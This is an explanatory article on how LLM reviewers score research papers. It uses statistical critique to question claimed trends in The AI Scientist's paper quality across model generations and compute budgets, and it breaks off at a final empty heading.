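# Using LLM reviewers to measure research quality across model generations and inference compute

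## What is an LLM reviewer, and why use one to track progress?

In peer review, scientific journals and conferences send a manuscript to independent experts before deciding whether to publish it. An LLM reviewer takes the experts' role. It is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, prompted to read a paper and return a score, a written review or an accept/reject decision. Some conferences already use LLM reviewers on papers by human researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran an AI review of every main-track submission to its 2026 conference, as Huang and Zhou note in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026).

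Researchers who build systems that write scientific papers also use LLM reviewers to grade the output. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, The AI Scientist, and the Automated Reviewer, an LLM reviewer they built to score its papers. They report that scores rose when a newer model wrote the papers and when the system had more computation for each one, and they expect further gains from future models. Whether the scores support that expectation depends on how the reviewer produces them and what they measure.

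### The review form

The Automated Reviewer fills in a form that human reviewers used at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022), a reviewer first writes prose: a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, a view on whether the authors have been open about limitations, and any ethical concerns. Then come the numbers. The reviewer rates three things from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent):

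- soundness, meaning whether the methods and evidence support the central claims;
- presentation, which covers the writing and how well the paper places itself among earlier work;
- contribution, meaning whether the question matters and the answer is original and useful.

Each reviewer gives the paper an overall score from 1 to 10 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 1 means the review is an educated guess, and a 5 means the reviewer knows the related work well and has checked the mathematics. An area chair, who is more senior, then reads all the reviews, writes a meta-review and recommends a decision.

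Each step of the overall score has a description. A 3 is for a paper with, for instance, technical flaws and weak evaluation. A 4 and a 5 are both for technically solid papers, and differ only in whether the reasons to reject outweigh the reasons to accept. A 9 or a 10 requires "groundbreaking impact". So low scores are largely about errors and high scores largely about importance. The step from 3 to 4 may not be as big as the step from 6 to 7, but averaging the scores treats them as equal. Scales also differ between forms, so a 4 means borderline reject on the 2022 form but borderline accept on the six-point scale NeurIPS uses for its 2026 competition track.

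The score should measure research quality, meaning whether the work is sound, new and worth knowing. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers to assess similar criteria, which it calls quality, originality and significance, and also clarity. Judging significance partly involves predicting whether other people are likely to use the ideas. Clarity is a quality of the write-up, and a clearly written paper can still be wrong.

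Getting an LLM to fill in the form is simple. Yamada and colleagues extract the raw text from the paper's PDF and give it to the model with the NeurIPS guidelines. They instruct the model to act as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and to reply in a fixed format with a named field for each entry, so that a script can read the numbers. The model relies only on the finished manuscript and its training, without a literature search or experiment logs. Human reviewers usually work from the finished paper too, so Yamada and colleagues limited the model to it to make the comparison fair.

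### Scores, comparisons and rankings

The simplest method is direct scoring, in which the LLM reviewer scores one paper per prompt. If it gives paper A a 6 and paper B a 5, A ranks above B.

However, LLM scores tend to cluster. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score 232 submissions to another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), from their titles and abstracts. They chose papers covering the whole range of human scores, but 97% of the LLM's scores fell between 6 and 8. Such scores can rank papers correctly and still be too high or too low. If human reviewers give three papers 2, 5 and 8, and the LLM gives them 6, 7 and 8, the ranking is the same, but with an acceptance threshold of 6, all three papers would get in on the LLM's scores and only one on the human scores. This matters for measuring progress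 because comparing last year's average of 3.2 with this year's 4.1 depends on the scores themselves, not just the ranking.

Pairwise comparison doesn't need a rating scale. The LLM reads two papers and answers "A" or "B" to indicate which is better. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) argues that these judgements are less affected by scale drift, and so still hold when the model or prompt changes, provided that the preferences are reasonably consistent. However, LLM judges are sometimes inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

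To get from many comparisons to a ranking, some researchers use Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each match between papers A and B, the rating of A changes as follows:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R'_A = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings, $E_A$ is A's expected result, and $S_A$ is its actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss). Suppose every paper starts at 1500. If A beats B, with an expected result of 0.5, A gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1516, while B drops to 1484. Suppose A is next compared with C, which has already risen to 1600. A's expected result is now only 0.38, so it would gain about 20 points for a win and lose about 12 for a loss.

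Elo ratings depend somewhat on the order in which the matches come. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. It gives each paper a latent score $\theta$ and sets the probability that paper $i$ beats paper $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If $i$ has won three of its four matches against $j$, and there are no other results, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Ranking papers doesn't require running every possible match. The 232 papers make 26,796 possible pairs, of which Huang and Zhou ran 1,160, and *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports a high-quality ranking from less than 2% of the possible pairs. One can turn a ranking into decisions by accepting every paper above a chosen rank, as in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026).

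These ratings are purely relative, so adding 100 points to every paper's rating would leave every prediction the same. If one tournament included only last year's machine-written papers and another only this year's, the two sets of ratings could not reveal any improvement. Tracking progress therefore requires putting old and new papers in the same tournament. Comparing papers also doesn't automatically rank them better than scoring them directly. In Huang and Zhou's tests, Elo and direct scoring came about equally close to the human ranking.

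### Why several reviews are merged

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt about the same paper can yield a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if the same papers went through scoring again. At 1 the scores repeat exactly, and at 0 they are noise. Huang and Zhou put it at 0.417 for single LLM scores. For human reviewers at ICLR 2025 they found 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for the average of the four or so that a paper receives. (The LLM figure compares a model with itself and the human figure compares different people, so this is no contest between the two.)

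The gain from averaging follows a standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula. If one score has reliability $r$, the mean of $k$ scores has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.327 and four reviewers, this comes to 0.66, which matches the observed value. With $r$ = 0.417 and five LLM scores, it comes to 0.78. Averaging five LLM scores per paper instead of using one also raised the correlation with human scores in Huang and Zhou's sample from 0.396 to 0.482.

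The Automated Reviewer generates five reviews from the same model with the same prompt. The model, acting as area chair, then merges them into one meta-review with its own scores and decision.

Merging reviews cancels only the errors that differ from one review to the next. If the model overrates papers written in confident prose, all five reviews will share that error. This is why reliability is a poor guide to validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of research quality. For example, a paper's word count is perfectly reliable but is not a valid measure of how good the research is.

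### Why researchers want automatic scores

The most obvious reason to use an LLM reviewer is that human review is slow. The AI Scientist takes between several hours and 15 hours to produce a paper, and the version that starts from human-written code costs about 10 to 15 dollars a paper. Human reviewing for NeurIPS 2022 began on 13 June, and authors heard the outcome on 14 September. Reviewers are already stretched, even without a large influx of machine-written papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice the previous year's number, and needed a programme committee of 28,000 people. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, report that expert assessment is so slow and costly that studies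 of AI-generated research use it for only some of the methods they test. The studies often choose those methods by their LLM scores, so the human check leaves out methods that the LLM reviewer scored poorly.

The other reason is that a research paper cannot be checked against a known answer, because it is supposed to claim something nobody knew before. A mathematics problem has a known solution, and a programming task can come with tests. These provide ground truth, a trusted answer that does not come from the grader being tested. For papers, the usual substitute is the verdict of human reviewers. Yamada and colleagues call past accept/reject decisions at ICLR their ground truth, although these show only what a committee decided about each paper.

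Citations are another substitute, but they do not agree especially well with review scores. Hoepner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.193 between review scores and citation rates across 15,002 accepted papers, and they regard neither as a definitive measure of scientific quality. Huang and Zhou found a much stronger correlation, 0.568, but on 126 papers from a sample they had built to include very bad and very good ones.

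### From a rising score to better research

In studies of progress, the author model is the language model at the core of the system that produced the paper. Its model generation is its place in the sequence of releases, which researchers usually approximate by release date. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a system uses while running a trained model, for example to reason for longer or attempt more experiments. It does not include the computation used to train the model. These studies typically find that an LLM reviewer's scores correlate with either model generation or inference compute.

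A correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (an exact line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (an exact line, with both rising together). The example below uses five invented papers. In it, a panel of experts later repeated every experiment and rated each paper's quality.

| Paper | Release year of author model | LLM reviewer's score | Quality according to the panel |
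|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2023 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2026 | 4 | 3 |

The years differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores differ from theirs by −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The products of these paired differences add up to 4. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squares, √(10 × 2) = 4.47, gives $r$ = 0.89, a strong correlation between score and release date. The scores rose from 2 in 2022 to 4 in 2026, but their correlation with the quality of the papers, calculated the same way, is exactly 0.

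Release date correlates with anything that has changed steadily over the same years, whether that is better experiments, smoother English or longer papers. Even if an LLM reviewer always picked out the better papers within each year, its scores might not correlate with release date, because average quality had not changed.

To infer better research from a rising score, one therefore has to show that the score tracks what human reviewers would say and that their judgements track research quality. Moderate correlations at both steps don't establish that the score tracks quality. If each correlation is 0.5 and the score is related to quality only through human judgement, the correlation between score and quality is the product, 0.25. If the score is also related to quality in other ways, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

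The most important further condition for measuring a trend is that both links hold equally for every author model and every budget. Differential bias, a scoring error that differs between the groups under comparison, distorts the trend. Suppose a reviewer adds half a point for polished prose, and only the newer author model writes polished prose. If both models write papers that deserve a 3, the newer model's paper scores 3.5 and the older model's scores 3, and the difference looks like progress. An error that is the same for every author model doesn't cause this problem. GPT-4o-mini's direct scores in Huang and Zhou's sample were 2.13 points too high on average, but if an LLM reviewer overrated every author model's papers by that much, the difference between old and new would still be correct.

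Human reviewers may share that weakness. In papers by people, good writing and careful work may often go together, so a reviewer who relies on the writing would not be far wrong. But a language model can write well without doing careful work. Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer against decisions on papers written by people, so their results don't show whether its scores are equally accurate for a paper by GPT-4, from 2023, and one by Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

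## What did The AI Scientist study measure, and what do its two trends show?

The AI Scientist produces a paper in four phases: generating ideas, running experiments, writing up the results and reviewing the manuscript. Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers from many runs. They plotted the scores against the author model's release date and, separately, against the number of experiments the system was allowed to run. A supplement to the preprint gives the details of both plots, and *Nature* published slightly revised versions of them in March 2026.

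### How the system makes a paper

The system builds an archive of research ideas in a field the user chooses. Each idea has a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.

The AI Scientist can run experiments in two modes. In the template-based mode, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another by editing that code. In the template-free mode, it writes its own code and explores many versions of an experiment by tree search. In an earlier report on this second version of the system, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) say they added tree search because the first version's experiments were often short-sighted.

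Each node in the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its own plan, code, results and plots. Each attempt can run for at most an hour. A node counts as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots. The system extends several nodes at a time, trying to repair the buggy ones and improve the working ones. GPT-4o chooses which working nodes to extend, based on factors such as their performance, how training went and how good the plots look.

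The search goes through four stages:

- a preliminary investigation, which ends once a basic version of the experiment runs;
- hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate until results are stable on at least two datasets;
- the main research agenda;
- ablation studies, which remove or vary one component at a time to see whether it matters.

After each stage, an LLM picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node. The last two stages stop only when they use up their node budget, so changing the budget is a convenient way to vary inference compute.

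One of the runs was about stopping image classifiers from relying on shortcuts. Its first node built a set of handwritten digits whose colour hints at the correct label. Later nodes fixed a crash and added two standard datasets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds (images in which the background usually indicates the type of bird). The ablation studies then varied settings such as the length of a warm-up period.

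Finally, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section, searches for papers to cite, and passes the finished PDF to the Automated Reviewer.

### Scores by release date

For the first plot, Yamada and colleagues list 11 author models from three companies:

- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3;
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4;
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

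The *Nature* plot differs slightly from this list. It has 13 labelled points, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each appearing twice, and it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Each point averages only six papers in the template-free mode (two on each of three ideas) and three in the template-based mode (one on each of three ideas). The template-free experiments all used the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, so those points show how well the system writes papers about one fairly narrow problem. The trend could look different on another.

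It is also unclear how much of the system changed along with the author model. The template-free version normally divides the work between several models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Claude Sonnet 4 plans and codes the experiments, GPT-4o looks at the plots, and a reasoning model such as o1 writes the manuscript. Yamada and colleagues describe the models in the plot as the system's "core model", but they mention the swap in a passage about code generation. If only the coding model changed, then the same model proposed the ideas for an "o3 paper" and a "GPT-4 paper", the same model possibly wrote both, and the plot reflects coding ability more than research ability in general.

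The fitted line in the *Nature* version rises with release date (R² = 0.517, p < 0.00001). R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, and its square root, 0.72, is the correlation coefficient. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if scores were unrelated to release date.

Yamada and colleagues write that paper quality, as judged by the Automated Reviewer, "consistently improves" with the model's release date, but the R² of 0.517 leaves almost half the variation in scores unexplained. The scores are also low in absolute terms. Papers by recent models approach a score of around 4 on the NeurIPS scale, which means borderline reject for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues consider that score borderline for a workshop, a smaller event attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance.

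### How many observations does the p-value rest on?

A p-value depends on how many independent observations there are as well as on the strength of the correlation. For $n$ observations with correlation $r$, the usual test computes

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up how often chance alone would give a value that large. The same $r$ gives a larger $t$, and so a smaller p-value, when $n$ is larger. The table shows what this means for the release-date trend, depending on what one counts as an observation.

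| What counts as one observation | n | Correlation needed for p < 0.00001 | p-value if r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author model | 11 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| A labelled point in *Nature* | 13 | 0.92 | 0.006 |
| A paper, if all 13 points were template-based | 39 | 0.64 | below 0.00001 |
| A paper, if all 11 models ran in both modes | 99 | 0.43 | below 0.00001 |

Yamada and colleagues give the number of papers behind each point but not the number of observations behind the fit. Their two published figures narrow it down, though. With R² = 0.517, the p-value falls below 0.00001 only if there are at least 30 observations. So they can't have run this test on 11 or 13 model averages. Most likely they used individual papers. Thirteen points with three or six papers each come to somewhere between 39 and 78 papers, which is enough. (The 99 in the last row would need 22 points, so it can't be the number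 behind the *Nature* plot.)

For a claim about model releases, the unit of analysis should be the model, not the paper. Suppose someone generated 500 papers with GPT-4 and 500 with Claude Sonnet 4, and the newer model's papers scored higher. The p-value would be tiny, but the study would still have compared only two models, which differ in many ways besides their age. Generating more papers with GPT-4 would only make the estimate of GPT-4's performance more precise. Whether the next model will do better depends on how much models vary, and the only way to learn that is to test more models.

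The evidence for the upward trend in scores is weaker when models, rather than papers, are the unit of analysis, but the trend is probably not a fluke. A correlation of 0.72 across 11 models has a p-value of about 0.01, which is much weaker evidence than a p-value below 0.00001. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the data could fit either a weak relationship or a very strong one. If 0.72 is the correlation across papers, the correlation across model averages is probably somewhat higher, since averaging removes some of the noise. Even 11 overstates the number of independent data points, because the models come from three companies and models from the same company tend to resemble each other.

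The key in the *Nature* plot labels the shaded band as a 95% confidence interval, but the caption describes shaded regions as the standard error, which would make the band about half as wide.

### Models that are missing from the trend

Yamada and colleagues also ran a larger test of the template-based mode, with four author models and three templates. The templates covered diffusion models (a kind of image generator, here used on simple two-dimensional data), small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Each model had about 50 ideas to work through per template. The Automated Reviewer scored all 269 papers that compiled.

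| Author model | Papers compiled, out of 154 ideas | Mean score: diffusion | Mean score: language | Mean score: grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 66 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Llama-3.1 405B came out in July 2024, two months after GPT-4o, and scored about one and a half points lower on every template. The release-date plot omits Llama and DeepSeek Coder, the only two models in the test with public weights. Adding Llama would barely change the line's slope, because July 2024 is near the middle of the period the plot covers, but it would add a lot of scatter and lower the R². A model's release date is only a rough guide to how well its papers will score, even among large models released within months of each other.

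The average scores in the same test don't show how often each model failed to finish a paper. GPT-4o often failed to produce valid LaTeX, the typesetting language the system writes papers in, and turned only 43 of its 154 ideas into papers. DeepSeek Coder finished 79, nearly twice as many, with about the same average score. The release-date plot has a fixed number of papers at each point, so it doesn't show failure rates either. This could hide some progress if newer models finish more of the papers they start.

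### Scores by number of experiments

The second plot shows results for one author model, Claude Sonnet 4, at different node budgets for the tree search. The budgets are 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, each split equally between the main research stage and the ablation stage.

Yamada and colleagues saved a checkpoint after the main research stage and reused it for every budget. Running the whole system from scratch each time would have added a lot of noise, because some runs start better than others. In the full run, the main stage produces 16 nodes. To simulate a smaller budget, they take only the first $k$ of these, with $k$ equal to 2, 4 or 8. The system picks the best of the $k$ nodes and starts a new ablation stage from it, which also gets $k$ nodes. For the 4-node budget, for example, it chooses between the first two main-stage nodes, runs two ablation nodes and writes the paper. For the 32-node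 budget, it chooses from all 16 and runs 16 ablation nodes.

This design is sensible because papers at different budgets start from the same idea and the same early code, so differences between them are more likely to come from the extra experiments. But the four points are less independent than four separate studies would be, because they all come from the same three ideas, again on Waterbirds and CelebA. If one idea happened to benefit a lot from extra experiments, it would affect the whole curve.

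The budgets also leave out the first two stages, which used a combined 32 or 40 nodes in the release-date runs. If the compute runs used similar numbers, the 4-node papers used about 36 to 44 nodes in total and the 32-node papers 64 to 72. An eightfold increase in the stated budget would then be less than a twofold increase in total experiments, and calling it "eight times the compute" would be misleading. This doesn't count against the result, and could make the gain more impressive because it took less additional compute than the budgets suggest.

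The vertical axis of the plot in *Nature* runs from 3.2 to 4.0, so the gain from 4 to 32 nodes is at most about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Yamada and colleagues call this a "strong correlation" between compute and quality but don't give a coefficient or a p-value. With only four budgets, a test on the averages could not be very convincing, because four unrelated numbers come out in rising order by chance once in 24 times.

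### Why 30 reviews are not 30 observations

The system wrote six papers at each budget, two on each of three ideas. The Automated Reviewer scored each paper five times, and the error bars are standard errors that treat the 30 scores as separate samples. The release-date plot uses the same arrangement of three ideas with two papers each, but its sample size is given as $n = 6$.

The standard error of an average is normally the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. That formula assumes the scores are independent, but scores from five reviews of the same paper mostly aren't. If the paper has a weak experiment, all five scores will tend to be low.

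Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. If there are $m$ scores per paper, and any two scores of the same paper have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the overall average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0, repeated reviews of a paper are as informative as reviews of new papers, and $D$ is 1. If $\rho$ is 1, all five reviews of a paper give the same score, $D$ is 5, and the 30 scores are only as informative as six independent ones. Yamada and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but 0.6 is a plausible value. With that value, $D$ = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 30 scores are as informative as 30 / 3.4, or about 9, independent ones.

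The answer doesn't depend much on the correlation assumed between two scores of the same paper. That correlation equals the reliability of a single score, which Huang and Zhou put at 0.417 for GPT-4o-mini. This value would leave about 11 independent scores. If each of the five scores merges five reviews, as in the Automated Reviewer's standard setup, it should be more repeatable. The reliability of 0.78 calculated earlier for an average of five reviews would leave only about 7.

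Error bars grow with the square root of the design effect, so with $D$ = 3.4 they should be 1.8 times as long as the plotted ones. Suppose that single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the mean scores at two budgets differ by half a point. Treating the 30 scores at each budget as independent gives a difference of 2.4 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant, but the correction reduces it to 1.3 standard errors, too few for most to call it significant.

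Even this treats the six papers as independent, and they come in pairs that share an idea. One can split the variance of a single score into a part due to the idea, a part due to the particular paper and a part due to the particular review. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{idea}}}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paper}}}{6} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{review}}}{30}$$

Suppose the idea accounts for 40% of the variance, the paper for 20% and the review for the remaining 40%. (The first two add up to the earlier $\rho$ of 0.6.) The variance of the average is then 0.18 of the variance of a single score, so the 30 scores are worth between 5 and 6 independent ones. Scoring each paper 100 times instead of five would shrink only the review term, which is already the smallest. A precise estimate of the average would have required more ideas.

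The trend might still be clearer than the corrected error bars suggest, because every budget uses the same three ideas. A good or bad idea shifts all four points together, so this part of the variation largely cancels out when comparing budgets. The right analysis would compare budgets within each idea and then check whether the gain appears in all three, though the result would rest on only three ideas.

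### From a trend to a "scaling law"

In the article, Yamada and colleagues call the release-date result a "clear trend". They also make a causal claim, that improvements to the underlying models "significantly improve" the papers, and a forecast, that this "strongly implies" much more capable versions of the system in future. Both rest on the correlation. The authors usually add that the Automated Reviewer judged the papers' quality.

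The announcements make bolder claims. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of the authors work, announced the discovery of "a clear scaling law". Three of the authors are affiliated with the Vector Institute in Toronto. Its blog post *The AI Scientist* (2026), which AI drafted and people edited, says both trends suggest "a scaling law for scientific quality" and calls the present system "a floor, not a ceiling".

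In machine learning, a scaling law is usually an equation relating a model's error to something its developers control, such as the amount of training data or computation. Researchers fit the equation to a series of smaller models, often over several orders of magnitude, and use it to predict how a larger one will perform. They can then train the larger model to test the prediction.

Neither plot offers much of this. Developers can't get better papers by changing a model's release date. Later models are more capable only on average, as Llama-3.1 405B's scores show, though the Vector Institute post relies on this pattern to call release date a good proxy for capability. The linear trend also can't continue indefinitely, because scores are on a ten-point scale. The number of nodes is closer to what a scaling law needs because researchers control it, but four budgets spanning a factor of eight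 are a narrow range to extrapolate from.

Treating the trend as a law means extrapolating far beyond the tested budgets to predict when papers would be accepted. Going from 4 to 32 nodes doubles the budget three times. If the average score rose by the full 0.8 points the plot's axis allows, each doubling would add about 0.27. Raising the average from 4 to 6, a weak accept at NeurIPS, would then take seven or eight more doublings, or about 6,000 nodes per paper. This estimate assumes that the gains never slow down, which can't be determined from four data points.

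### What has happened since

The newest author model in either plot dates from June 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since. No one seems to have repeated the compute experiment with a 2026 model or published criticism of either plot.

A few later studies address similar questions. *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduces a competing system, includes scores for 15 papers by the second version of The AI Scientist. The scores come from ScholarPeer, an LLM reviewer that runs on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro and can search the literature. It gave the papers an average of 2.5 out of 10 and accepted none. On four-point scales, they averaged 3.1 for clarity but 1.5 for soundness.

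This 2.5 is lower than the 3.2 to 4.0 in the compute plot, but it doesn't show that the system got worse, because the research tasks and the reviewer were different. ScholarPeer scores for new papers also can't be used to extend the original trend. The same study also reports results for only the strongest of three runs on each task, and this selection alone raises the average from 2.5 to 3.4. That increase of 0.9 is larger than the gain in the compute plot, which is at most 0.8.

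*The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) is the closest thing to a new version of the release-date trend. It plots reviewer scores against model release date for 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its work. Each combination completed the same five research tasks, for 70 projects in all. The uncertainty band around the line comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing 14 combinations at random from the original 14, with repeats allowed, refitting the line, and doing this 10,000 times. Drawing whole combinations is better than drawing individual papers because it doesn't treat five papers by the same combination as independent evidence about release dates. However, combinations that share a model or a harness are still related.

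The tasks also had measurable outcomes, so the reviewer's scores could be checked against them. Across the 70 projects, reviewer scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the final result's performance, after both were converted to ranks within each task. The relationship was positive on four of the five tasks. It was strongest for hyperparameter optimisation and almost absent for learned optimisation, where the aim is to train one network to train others. A correlation of 0.44 means that performance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so a high score is only weak evidence that any single paper has a better result. Yamada and colleagues' two plots have no comparable check and depend on the Automated Reviewer's record with papers written by people.

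## How closely do LLM reviewers agree with human reviewers, and how good is that yardstick?

ICLR publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so its submissions are a convenient test for an LLM reviewer. Yamada and colleagues had the Automated Reviewer accept or reject 1,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 and a further set from 2025, then compared its decisions with the conference's. The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model's training data may have included the earlier decisions but ended before the 2025 ones, so it can't have memorised those.

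Yamada and colleagues used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment for their human comparison. The organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two committees, each with its own reviewers and area chairs. Yamada and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and graded the other committee's decisions against them.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the share of papers a reviewer classifies correctly, calculated separately for accepted and rejected papers and then averaged. Deciding by coin toss or rejecting every paper scores 50%.

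| | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Second human committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 17% | 17% | 52% |
| Raw accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| Raw accuracy of rejecting everything | 65% | 56% | 73% |

The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee on balanced accuracy but is far more lenient. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 58% of the older papers, compared with ICLR's 35%, and about 66% of the 2025 papers, compared with ICLR's 44%.

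The human committee wrongly accepted 96 papers and wrongly rejected 107, so it wasn't especially strict. Its two error rates look so different because the first committee had rejected 558 papers and accepted only 206. Both committees were filling a conference with limited space, while the Automated Reviewer had no quota.

When most papers are rejected, raw accuracy is a poor measure of any reviewer, because a rule that rejects everything also scores well. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's raw accuracy was no better than that rule's. The second human committee barely beat the rule, agreeing with the first committee on 561 of 764 papers, while the rule would have matched on 558.

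### The reviewing model and the prompt set the strictness

Yamada and colleagues compared several models and prompts before settling on a design. The error margins of around ten points suggest they used roughly 100 papers for this comparison.

| Reviewing model and prompt | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 54% |
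| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 58% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% | 73% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 63% |
| o4-mini, told to accept when uncertain | 88% | 0% | 56% |

The false-accept rate ranged from 3% to 74% depending on the choice of model alone. Telling o4-mini what to do when uncertain also had a large effect. When told to reject, it had almost the same false-accept rate as the human committee. Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement with this instruction and kept the original prompt, so the final reviewer's leniency is partly a design choice.

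Merging five reviews raised balanced accuracy to 77%, the highest of any version, so this became the final design. It scored lower in the main validation, at 69% and 66%, as expected after picking the best of about a dozen noisy results.

All of these figures concern accept/reject decisions, but the trends in the previous section are in scores. Yamada and colleagues report one measure that normally uses scores, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. However, their AUC values (0.69 and 0.65) are almost exactly what the two error rates alone would produce, which suggests that they calculated the AUC from the decisions. None of their six measures compares the LLM reviewer's scores with human scores.

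### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's accuracy with the human committee's on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They found no significant difference (p = 0.319 for the older papers and p = 0.921 for 2025) and concluded that the two are comparable.

A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. A study with ten papers would almost never find a significant difference between any two reviewers. The confidence interval is more informative. For the 2025 papers, the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about 6 points worse than the human committee to 5 points better. The committee is only 16 points above chance, so a reviewer 6 points worse would lose more than a third of that lead.

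To show equivalence, researchers have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, ideally in advance, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. The Automated Reviewer would pass on both sets of papers with a limit of 10 points but fail on both with a limit of 5. More papers would narrow the interval, but the human figures would still come from a different conference with different submissions, a problem Yamada and colleagues acknowledge.

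That difference also affects F1, the one measure on which the Automated Reviewer did significantly better than people. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's accepts that are correct with the share of truly accepted papers that the reviewer finds. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.62 and 0.67 on the ICLR sets, against 0.49 for the human committee in the NeurIPS experiment. But F1 tends to be higher when a set contains more accepted papers, and they made up 35% and 44% of the ICLR sets, against 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. If the Automated Reviewer had made errors at the same rates on a set with 27% accepted papers, its F1 scores would have been about 0.54 and 0.51, which removes most of its advantage.

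### What an acceptance is worth when good papers are rare

The mix of papers matters even more when a reviewer screens machine-written research, because good papers may be much rarer there than at ICLR. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 (5%) deserve acceptance, and the Automated Reviewer makes errors at its 2025 rates:

- It accepts 83% of the 50 deserving papers, or about 42.
- It accepts 52% of the 950 undeserving papers, or 494.

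The LLM reviewer accepts about 536 papers, and only about 8% of them deserve it. At the 44% acceptance rate of the 2025 ICLR set, about 56% of the papers it accepts would deserve it. If only 5% of papers deserved acceptance, the human committee's error rates would give about 13%, which is still poor.

The share of papers that such a reviewer accepts is also a weak signal of improvement. If 10% of a system's papers deserved acceptance instead of 5%, the share accepted would rise only from 53.6% to 55.1%. A small change to the prompt could easily have a bigger effect. These figures assume that the reviewer's error rates are the same for papers written by machines as for papers written by people.

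### Newer models on newer papers

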